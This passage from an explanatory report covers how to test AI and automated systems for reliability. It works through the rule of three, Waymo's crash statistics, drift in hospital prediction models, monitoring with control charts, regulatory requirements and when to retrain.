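The checker's overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the first model's mistakes it will catch. Suppose two models each answer 95 of 100 questions correctly. If both give the same wrong answers to the same five questions, the second model will approve everything the first one writes, including all five errors. Anyone choosing a checker therefore has to test how often it flags the first model's actual mistakes.

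A check based on different evidence is usually more independent than a check by a different model. For the ship, that evidence could have come from port records, a photograph of the cargo or a customs specialist who read the manifest without knowing the chatbot's conclusion. Two people who read the same AI-written report are no more independent than two runs of one model, because both depend on the same claim about the cargo.

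### Compared with what?

People misread manifests and miss diagnoses without AI too, so a wrong decision made with AI is not enough to show that AI made things worse. The fair comparison is with the decisions the same people would have made without it.

Suppose analysts working alone misidentify the cargo on 3% of manifests, and a chatbot working alone misidentifies it on 5%. If a reviewer catches 80% of the chatbot's errors, only 1% of manifests are still wrong. If the reviewer catches 40%, 3% are still wrong, and the military gains only speed. Banning the chatbot would triple the error rate in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second.

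Speed also changes the comparison. If analysts alone can read 1,000 manifests a month, an error rate of 3% gives 30 mistakes. If AI lets them read 5,000 with an error rate of 1%, they make 50. Whether this is an improvement depends on what would have happened to the other 4,000 ships. If one of them was carrying weapons components, not reading its manifest would also have been a mistake, though a count of false reports wouldn't include it. But each false report can set off a military operation, so 20 more of them could do serious harm. One of CNN's sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster", and this is true even if AI doesn't make bad ideas more likely.

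Errors made with AI are also more likely to repeat. A hundred analysts working alone will misread different entries for different reasons, and a colleague who looks at the same manifest may well notice the mistake. If they all use one chatbot that mistakes a certain type of pump for a weapons component, they will all make that mistake on every ship that carries the pump. Many simultaneous failures can therefore be more likely even when the average error rate is the same. A shared error is easier to fix once someone finds it, because one correction reaches every user.

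The best way to make the comparison is to randomly assign cases to people working with or without AI, then count the wrong decisions or the patients harmed. In MetroHealth's randomised trial of sepsis alerts, which did part of this, patients received antibiotics faster. But MetroHealth involved its pharmacists, and a hospital that used the same alerts without doing so might not get the same benefit.

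## How much testing would show that a system is reliable enough to use?

A trial on a few hundred patients can reveal common errors, but rare ones may not occur in it. Suppose a hospital tests an assistant that drafts medication lists and finds no dangerous mistakes in 300 cases. The true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

### The rule of three

If a system fails on each case with probability p, and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on p is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

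(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Testing needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Under 1 failure in 100 cases | 300 cases |
| Under 1 in 10,000 cases | 30,000 cases |
| Under 1 in a million cases | 3 million cases |
| Under 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one unit |

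A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. If one of the hospital's 300 lists had contained a dangerous mistake, the upper limit would have been about 1.6%.

To pass such a test reliably, a system has to make dangerous mistakes much less often than the claimed limit. A system that makes them in 0.5% of cases, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without one. Even at 0.1%, the chance is only 74%.

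### Once in a billion hours

Some safety-critical systems, such as the flight controls of airliners, must fail less than once in a billion hours. A manufacturer that ran 1,000 units in parallel would still need about 340 years to show this. If its engineers changed the software in the meantime, they would have to start again or argue that the change had introduced no new faults.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method avoids this problem. One candidate, the reliability growth model, extrapolates from how the time between failures lengthens as engineers fix faults. If that time grows from 10 hours to 1,000 during testing, the engineers would have to extend the trend to a million times the longest gap they had seen to predict a gap of a billion hours.

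Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the required reliability is sometimes beyond what engineers can build, but more often beyond what they can demonstrate. An aircraft's software may well be reliable enough even though no feasible test can prove it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points to the same difficulty in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. The standard highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, yet its writers recognise that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate very high reliability.

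### The miles a driverless car would need

The standard for driverless cars is lower if they only have to be as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in their RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*. By the rule of three, a car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

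Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. The 95% margin of error on a count of N deaths is about 1.96/√N as a fraction of the count, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, accepted the 400-year estimate but asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the same distance in 14 years. The calculation is correct, but customers would probably be driving the cars in a fleet that large, and everyone on the road would be taking part in the test. Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could prove before release.

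Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, cites another RAND study in favour of early release. The study found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument works only if the first cars are in fact slightly safer, which test driving can't establish in advance.

The human death rate also changes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022. At that rate, the required distance would fall to 224 million miles, but only because people had become worse drivers.

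### What the mileage shows so far

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the 275 million in the RAND calculation. The company says this is still too few miles to compare deaths, and it doesn't report deaths as a separate category. RAND's 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody had died. That figure is also based on a national death rate that includes freeways and rural roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

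Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are based on these counts and account only for chance variation in Waymo's own crashes.

| Outcome of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
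| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The figure for serious injuries is the least certain, because it is based on three crashes and Waymo classifies a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. Three additional serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction to 90%.

The benefit also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected at that rate.

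The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The ratio is 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40), so Waymo's rate was probably 60% to 75% lower.

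None of the 64 crashes was fatal, but 50 million miles is too few to estimate Waymo's fatal crash rate precisely. Human drivers in the study were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have about a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without one. By the rule of three, Waymo's rate could have been as high as 6 per 100 million miles.

The results for cyclists were just as uncertain. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human rate, but the interval ran from 62% below the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo's own later data, covering more than five times the distance, show nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 expected at the human rate.

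IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives no crash rates for Waymo's rivals because these companies publish little or no mileage. It lists only the number of crashes serious enough to report, which was 50 for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for other companies, including crashes with a human supervisor in the car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage but can't show whether a company's cars crash more often than people do.

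### Which crashes, and which drivers?

The driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS study had 372 reported crashes on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% above the human rate without adjusting for differences in reporting. Until June 2025, US rules required companies to report almost any physical contact involving their driverless cars, whereas people don't tell the police about some 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes.

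Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes for 25 of the 372 crashes and maybe for 39, and counted both groups. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective, but Waymo's rate would equal the human one only if they had wrongly excluded about 139 of the other 308 crashes, which seems unlikely.

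Estimates of the human crash rate vary even more. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the wider urban area and make neither adjustment. Waymo's injury crash rate is much lower than the human rate in both calculations, by 90% and 76%, but a fivefold difference between baselines could change the conclusion for a company with a smaller advantage.

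Another objection is that the average driver is too low a standard. Human crash rates include those of drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues stress that a lower crash rate than theirs doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo says that the mileage of sober, attentive drivers isn't readily available, and that no public data cover taxi and ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of crash outcomes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a narrower comparison by Chen and Shladover (2024) of crash rates in San Francisco for Uber drivers, supervised automated cars, and driverless cars from Waymo and Cruise.

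Insurance data indicate that Waymo's safety results look nearly as good against new cars with modern driver aids, although CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests they might look less impressive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes a comparison of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars. The insurer Swiss Re carried out that study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

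Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures. Nobody was in the Waymo vehicle in 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, so there were fewer people to hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is 82%, the same as its reduction in injuries.

Some of the remaining biases may make Waymo look less safe than it is. Crash rates are higher late at night, and Waymo can't adjust for this because the human mileage data are annual averages. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of those involving human drivers. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night than human drivers do, its advantage is probably larger than measured.

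A more serious limitation is that the 271.3 million miles combine many versions of the software. If the latest version had driven 10 million of those miles and caused twice as many injury crashes per mile as the earlier ones, the overall rate would be only about 4% higher.

### Why a real test proves less than the formula

The rule of three assumes independent cases. If the hospital's 300 medication lists came from 30 patients with ten lists each, an assistant that misread one patient's allergy would probably do so in several of that patient's lists. With m cases per patient and a correlation of r between them, 300 cases give about as much information as 300/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. For m = 10 and r = 0.5, that is about 55 cases, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to about 5.5%.

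The test cases also have to resemble those the system will handle in use, and because of distribution shift they often don't. If 1% of the hospital's patients are newborns and the test included none, the assistant could fail on every newborn, which would bring the overall failure rate to 1% or more even if the hospital had tested it on a million adults.

Someone also has to decide which outputs count as failures, and the reference answers they use may be wrong. Suppose 1% of the pharmacist's answers contain a mistake. A perfect assistant would then appear to fail about three times in 300 cases. An assistant that matched all 300 answers would have made the same mistakes as the pharmacist, so its true failure rate could be about 2%, with 1% from the rule of three and 1% from the pharmacist's mistakes. A claim of one failure in a million would require reference answers that are wrong less than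 once in a million, and it is hard to imagine a panel of doctors being that accurate.

Test items can also leak into a model's training data. If a language model has already seen 200 of the 300 cases along with their answers, only the other 100 test its ability, and the upper limit on its failure rate is 3%. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk, but the results can still mislead if developers use them to choose between versions. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%. Each has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 cases, so the chance that at least one passes is nearly two-thirds. The developer could then release that version with a clean test result, even though it is no better than the others. Testing it on 300 new cases would usually reveal at least one failure.

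### Other evidence, and what it assumes

One response to the huge number of tests required by the rule of three is that engineers already know something about the system. In a Bayesian calculation, they use their knowledge of the design and of similar systems to assign a probability to each possible failure rate before testing, then update those probabilities with the results. Suppose they give a 90% chance that a system fails once in a million cases and a 10% chance that it fails once in 1,000. A run of 3,000 clean cases would be very unlikely at the higher rate, so the probability that the system has the lower rate rises to 99.4%. This supports a claim of one failure in a million cases with a thousandth of the testing that the rule of three would require.

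Most of that confidence came from the assumption that only two rates were possible. Suppose the engineers had assigned probabilities of 80% to a failure rate of one in a million, 10% to one in 10,000 and 10% to one in 1,000. After 3,000 clean cases, the one-in-10,000 rate would still have a probability of 8.5%, because a system that fails that often usually gets through 3,000 cases without failing. Without prior knowledge, the calculation gives no more confidence than the rule of three. If all failure rates are equally plausible at the start, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + s) chance of surviving another s hours, so after one clean year the chance of a second is 50%.

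Testing hard cases directly is another way to save effort. According to VentureBeat, Waymo has tested its software in thousands of scenarios in which a car must brake or steer immediately to avoid a collision. Suppose such situations arise once in 100,000 miles and the car handles 3,000 of them without a crash. Its failure rate in these situations is then below one in 1,000, or less than one crash per 100 million miles. It would take 300 million miles of ordinary driving to show the same. The calculation assumes that the engineers know how often each hard situation arises, that their list is complete and that the car almost never fails in easy situations. The last assumption could be wrong, because software might mistake a shadow for a wall and crash on an empty road in daylight, where human drivers rarely do.

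Simulation can produce millions of hard cases. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results assume that the simulated sensors, road surfaces and people behave like real ones. They also cover only crashes that humans have had, and a machine may have other kinds. Simulating a billion miles would measure the failure rate in the simulator very precisely, but it wouldn't correct for any difference between the simulator and real roads.

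A designer can also add redundancy. If two separately written programs each fail once in 10,000 cases and fail independently, both fail together only once in 100 million, and testing each one takes only about 30,000 cases. But if 1% of the first program's failures also defeat the second, they fail together once in a million cases, 100 times as often. Engineers would need millions of test cases to discover this, and redundancy was supposed to make that much testing unnecessary. Butler and Finelli therefore concluded that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at these levels. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that using separately designed versions improves reliability, but no agreement on how much. Independence is an even riskier assumption for language models trained on much the same text.

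Restricting where a system operates makes the test more relevant, though it doesn't reduce the number of cases needed. Waymo's current cities get almost no snow, so its record needn't cover snow. A hospital could limit its assistant to adults on common drugs and test it on 3,000 such patients. This assumes that a person or the software notices when a case falls outside the limits, and that conditions inside them stay the same. Teoh and colleagues warn that Waymo's results may not apply to the next cities it enters.

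Developers can combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo prepares one before it puts driverless cars on the road and later checks it against crash statistics. The chance that the argument is wrong limits how much reliability it can support. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a serious flaw, such as a missing scenario or a false assumption of independence, and that a flawed system would fail once in 1,000 cases. The expected failure rate is then at least one in 100,000, however good the rest of the evidence is. To claim one in a million, the developer would have to be at least 99.9% sure that the argument has no such flaw. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

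## How is a system tested again once it is in use?

A test before deployment can only use past cases. A hospital may later replace its laboratory equipment, redesign its admission form or begin to treat older patients, and the model will keep producing scores that look the same as before. A bigger test wouldn't solve this, because even three million clean cases from last year contain no information about a form the hospital introduces this year.

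### How much performance declines

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) simulated deployments of four common types of model on 32 datasets about weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. They trained each model on a year of data and compared its error at a randomly chosen later date with its error at the start. Performance declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, even though they had excluded datasets with abrupt changes. On one dataset, a simple linear model stayed accurate while a neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated rapidly, so good performance in the first year is weak evidence of good performance in the second.

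Those were simulations with small models, and the 91% is the share of combinations that got worse, not how much worse they got. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems that doctors at one large healthcare organisation were using. The performance of all four declined during the 18 to 24 months of the study, although nobody changed the models or their thresholds.

| System | AUROC before launch | AUROC after first six months | Calibration slope before launch | Calibration slope after first six months |
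|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The calibration slope is 1 when predicted risks are spread out correctly, and below 1 when they are too extreme. It comes from fitting a line to the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). For the sepsis model after the first six months, the slope was 0.69 and the intercept −0.41. If both come from the same fitted line, then

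log odds of actual risk = −0.41 + 0.69 × log odds of predicted risk

A prediction of 80% then corresponds to an actual risk of about 63%, and a prediction of 5% to about 8%. A hospital that treats patients whose predicted risk is above a fixed threshold would treat the wrong group.

Calibration also declined first. Over the first three months, the average calibration slope was 0.08 lower than before launch, while the average AUROC was only 0.01 lower. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have noticed the decline late.

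The first part of the decline may not be ageing, because a model's test data can already differ from its real inputs at launch. But performance kept falling after the first six months. Four systems at one organisation are too few to estimate what share of hospital models decline, and researchers may be less likely to publish a study that found no change. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUROC stayed near 0.70 for 19 weeks.

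A much larger study found a decline with a different cause. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score that estimates each patient's risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied the original formula to about 5.5 million veterans a year. Among the tenth with the highest scores, 18.3% of those scored in 2016 went into hospital or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3% of those scored in 2020. The drop meant about 18,000 more false positives. There was no significant change before the pandemic.

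The model ranked patients almost as well as before, identifying about 48% of the true cases in both years. But the share of veterans who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the system still flagged the top 10% of patients. At those rates, about 14% of flags should be correct (0.48 × 3.0/10), which is almost exactly the measured value. A tester who looked only at the share of flags that were correct would have mistaken the drop in hospitalizations and deaths for a decline in the model's performance.

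### Testing at intervals

Periodic testing repeats the original test on recent cases, for example every three months. A hospital could retest a sepsis model as follows.

1. Choose the measure and the limit for action before looking at any results. The hospital might decide to investigate if sensitivity falls significantly below its original 90%. Someone who sees the result first can usually find a reason why 82% is acceptable.
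2. Take a random sample of recent patients, including patients who had no alarm. The alarms alone show how many were correct, but not how many cases the model missed.
3. Get labels that the testers can trust. Two doctors could read each chart without seeing the score, using the same definition of sepsis as the original test, and a third could settle disagreements.
4. Compare the result with the baseline, allowing for chance, and look separately at groups such as newborns or patients in intensive care.
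5. If the result crosses the limit, find the cause before changing the model.

*Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a review about diabetic kidney disease, also recommends that hospitals set limits in advance.

The last step matters because the model may not be at fault. Suppose the laboratory switches its glucose results from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre. A normal reading of 90 becomes 5, which the model treats as a medical emergency. The developers should convert the units. If they retrained the model on the new readings instead, they would have to retrain it again when the laboratory corrected the mistake.

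### How many patients a retest needs

To detect a fall in sensitivity from p₀ to p₁, the number of true cases needed is about

n = (1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the top of the fraction is (0.588 + 0.336)², or 0.854. Dividing by 0.01 and rounding up gives 86 cases.

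| Fall in sensitivity | True cases needed | Patients needed at 1% prevalence | Patients needed at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 24 | 2,400 | 240 |
| 90% to 80% | 86 | 8,600 | 860 |
| 90% to 85% | 316 | 31,600 | 3,160 |

A hospital with 1,000 suitable patients a month and a prevalence of 1% would need almost nine months to collect 86 cases, and would still have a one in five chance of missing the fall. The formula also assumes that the original 90% is exact. If that figure came from a test of the same size as the new one, each test would need about 199 cases.

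Reading all 8,600 charts at five minutes each takes over 700 hours. Reading a sample takes less time but can give an imprecise estimate of sensitivity. Suppose the hospital reads every chart with an alarm and a random tenth of the rest. If the model still has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, about 500 of these patients had an alarm, and about nine of the other 8,100 had sepsis that the model missed. The hospital would read about 1,300 charts and expect to find only one missed case. If it found none, it would estimate sensitivity at 100%, and if it found two, at about 79%.

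A hospital looking for missed cases would do better to concentrate on patients without an alarm who later received antibiotics, went into intensive care or died, because most missed cases are probably in this group. A small random sample of the remaining patients would still help check that assumption.

### Continuous monitoring

Months can pass between periodic tests, while continuous monitoring tracks a system's inputs, outputs and outcomes as they arrive. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* points out that indirect monitoring can miss drift that matters to patients, while monitoring outcomes requires labels that may not be available. It adds that US and European regulators encourage monitoring but don't specify how to detect drift.

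Inputs give the earliest warning of a problem because software can count missing values immediately, without waiting to learn who fell ill. In Kopanitsa's study, lower calibration was more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients' characteristics. For instance, recent vital signs and laboratory results were increasingly missing when the ward and sepsis models calculated their scores.

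A change in the inputs is a reason to test the model, but not proof that it has become worse. Vela and colleagues found models that stayed accurate for years while their data shifted. Changes in the outputs are also inconclusive. If the share of patients with an alarm doubles in a week, either the model has a fault or the hospital has more sick patients.

A control chart helps staff distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose a hospital has 400 sepsis alarms a month, and 15% of them are normally correct. The monthly percentage has a standard deviation of √(0.15 × 0.85/400), or about 1.8 percentage points. The chart shows each month's percentage with limits three standard deviations above and below the baseline, here about 20.4% and 9.6%. Staff investigate when a point falls outside these limits, which happens by chance about once in 370 months.

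False alarms become more common when people check more often or use tighter limits. If the hospital applied a 5% significance test to each month's new data, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year in which nothing had changed. With weekly tests, the chance would be 93%. Even with limits of three standard deviations, a dashboard that checked 20 measures every day would produce about 20 false alarms a year.

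Wide limits make the chart slow to detect small declines. If the share of correct alarms fell to 12% and stayed there, each month would have only about a 7% chance of falling below the lower limit, so detection would take more than a year on average. A cumulative sum chart is faster because it adds up small shortfalls. Each month, the hospital subtracts that month's share of correct alarms from 15%, subtracts an allowance of one percentage point, and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero. At 12%, the total rises by an average of two points a month. With a limit of eight points, the hospital would typically detect the decline in about five months, and the chart would give false alarms no more often than the ordinary chart.

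### Late and distorted outcomes

Some predictions can't be checked for weeks or months. In Kopanitsa's study, the hospital knew within 1 to 3 days whether a patient had gone into intensive care, but a sepsis diagnosis took 3 to 14 days and an outpatient diagnosis took 2 to 8 weeks. The veterans' score predicts events over 90 days, so nobody can fully test a January score until April.

Testing too early can also bias the result. If a clinic tests its model after three weeks, it will have labels mainly for the patients whose illness was easy to diagnose, and the model was probably more accurate on those patients. The clinic should wait until it has nearly all the labels for a given month, and use input monitoring in the meantime.

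Another problem is that an alarm can lead to treatment that prevents the event the model predicted. Suppose 50 patients would deteriorate without early treatment, and a model flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent half of the 40 deteriorations.

| | Without treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 |
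| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |

The more often doctors prevent the events a model predicts, the less accurate the model looks. If they prevented all 40 deteriorations, the model would appear from the records never to have been right. This effect may explain part of the decline in Kopanitsa's study. Preventing events among high-scoring patients makes high predictions look too high, which lowers the calibration slope. The two systems that prompted staff to act, for deterioration and sepsis, had the largest falls in slope.

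Alarms can also make a model look better than it is. If doctors look harder for sepsis in patients with an alarm, they will record mild cases that they would miss in other patients. Each recorded case counts as a correct alarm, while an equally mild case that doctors miss in a patient without an alarm counts as a healthy patient.

The cleanest solution is to hide some alarms at random and compare outcomes, as MetroHealth did in its trial of sepsis alerts. This is hard to justify once doctors believe that the alarms save lives. A hospital can more easily run the model for a few months before launch without showing its alarms, which gives a baseline unaffected by them but can't reveal later drift. After launch, doctors could review the readings from before each alarm and judge whether the patient already needed treatment. Their judgments would be partly subjective, but treatment after the alarm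 couldn't alter those earlier readings. Treatment prompted by alarms also distorts any model that developers retrain on the hospital's records.

### Language models and unannounced changes

A hospital can test a language model every week, and after every known change, on a fixed set of questions whose answers its pharmacists have agreed on. Using the same questions each time makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the system answers 450 of 500 questions correctly before an update and 438 afterwards. If those scores, 90.0% and 87.6%, came from two separate samples of questions, the difference would be too small to show a real change. But if the questions were the same, and 20 answers went from right to wrong while only eight went from wrong to right, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

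Some answers will change between runs of the same model, so the hospital should run the test set several times on one version to learn how much variation is normal.

A fixed test set also goes out of date. New guidelines can make an agreed answer wrong, and staff start asking about drugs that the set doesn't cover. So experts also need to review a random sample of real outputs, comparing each claim with the patient's record.

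These reviews detect only large changes quickly. If 2% of discharge summaries contain a serious error, a reviewer who reads 200 a month will find about four with errors. If the rate doubles, the average rises to eight. An alarm set to go off at eight or more would detect the doubled rate in only about 55% of months, and at the old rate it would still go off by chance in about one month in 20.

A vendor can also change the model without telling the hospital. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, reported that OpenAI hadn't released benchmark data for every update. James Zou, a Stanford researcher who co-authored a study of the model's changes, said it was very difficult to tell in general whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse. An update can improve the model for most users and still make it worse at the one task a hospital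 depends on.

Some vendors let customers keep using a fixed version of a model. A hospital can do this to avoid unexpected changes, but vendors eventually withdraw old versions, so its contract should give it enough notice to test the replacement. The hospital also needs to record which version produced each output. Changes to the instructions, the search tool or the documents that the model reads can affect outputs as much as a new version does, and the hospital may have made those changes itself.

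### How many hospitals test locally

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 US survey in which about 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records. The table shows how many of those hospitals evaluated it.

| Type of evaluation | At least some models | All or most models | Don't know |
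|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| After launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that the survey asked about evaluation with the hospital's or health system's own data, so the answers describe local testing. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* states that only 58.1% of hospitals monitored their models after launch, and *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives the same percentage. This figure almost certainly refers to hospitals that monitored all or most of their models, because 79% monitored at least some.

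Both figures may be too high. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and Chang and colleagues could adjust for known differences such as size but not for a hospital's interest in testing. The answers are also self-reported, usually by the head of information technology, and hospitals may define monitoring very differently. A hospital could answer "yes" whether it counted alarms once a year or reviewed patient charts every quarter. Almost one in five respondents didn't know whether their hospital monitored its models.

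Small hospitals probably need the most help with retesting. Local testing for accuracy and bias was more common in larger hospitals and those in a health system. A small hospital also sees fewer patients, so it takes longer to collect the 86 true cases that a retest might need. Several hospitals could pool their results, but the combined figure might hide a failure at one of them.

### What the rules require

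Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. Article 72 requires them to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data for as long as the system is in use. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy or a testing interval, so how well a system is retested depends largely on the quality of the provider's plan.

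The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as the triage of emergency patients, and from August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The Act doesn't apply to systems that are solely for military use.

In the United States, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testing of AI in military systems to keep pace with model development and continue while forces are using the AI. Testers must have an independent set of test data that they don't share with the developers, and it should include kinds of cases that were not in the training data. Withholding the data guards against leaked test questions, and including new kinds of cases reveals some of the effects of distribution shift.

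However, the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until methods for testing them mature. It therefore has no procedure for retesting a chatbot like the one that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) covers the testing and use of autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to update this directive within 90 days and review it every year. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending.

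The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), also says that machine-learning systems should still be assessed after fielding, but it is less clear who would do the work. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the secretary of defense cut the staff of the main operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025. The office then dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list, and it hasn't adapted its methods to general-purpose models that vendors update every few months. In 2026, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, made 13 recommendations on military testing, including policy revisions to require iterative testing and continuing user feedback. The Pentagon fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

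## When does retraining make a system more reliable, and when less?

When a retest shows that a model has become worse, its owner can do anything from moving the alarm threshold to buying a different model. Smaller changes need less data and are easier to undo, so it makes sense to start with the smallest one that addresses the fault. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends a similar order, from simple recalibration to full retraining.

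| Change | What it alters | Fault it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | The score that triggers an alarm | More alarms than staff can answer, or too many missed cases |
| Recalibrate | How scores convert to probabilities | Risks that are consistently too high, too low or too extreme |
| Refit on recent data | The weights on the existing inputs | A changed relation between inputs and outcome |
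| Retrain fully | The inputs, the outcome definition and the weights | A missing input, a missing kind of patient or a poor definition |
| Replace | The whole design | A design that can't do the task |

Moving the threshold needs no training. *Predictive Maintenance in Building Facilities* describes software that predicts equipment faults and lets maintenance staff change the threshold themselves. But neither a new threshold nor a standard recalibration changes how the model ranks cases. If a hospital's model gives septic patients lower scores than healthy ones, the hospital has to refit, retrain or replace the model.

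Refitting takes more data than recalibration because every weight is an estimate with its own error. For a simple model fitted to n patients, estimating k numbers adds roughly k/(2n) to the cross-entropy loss on new patients. With 500 recent patients, recalibration (two numbers) adds about 0.002, while refitting 50 weights adds 0.05. Refitting is therefore better only if keeping the old weights adds more than about 0.048 to the loss. With 20,000 patients, that threshold falls to 0.0012.

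None of these changes is the right response to a broken input, such as a laboratory result in the wrong units. *High Time for Pathology AI* therefore treats retraining as an option once someone has found the cause of a shift, not as an automatic response.

### What regular retraining gains

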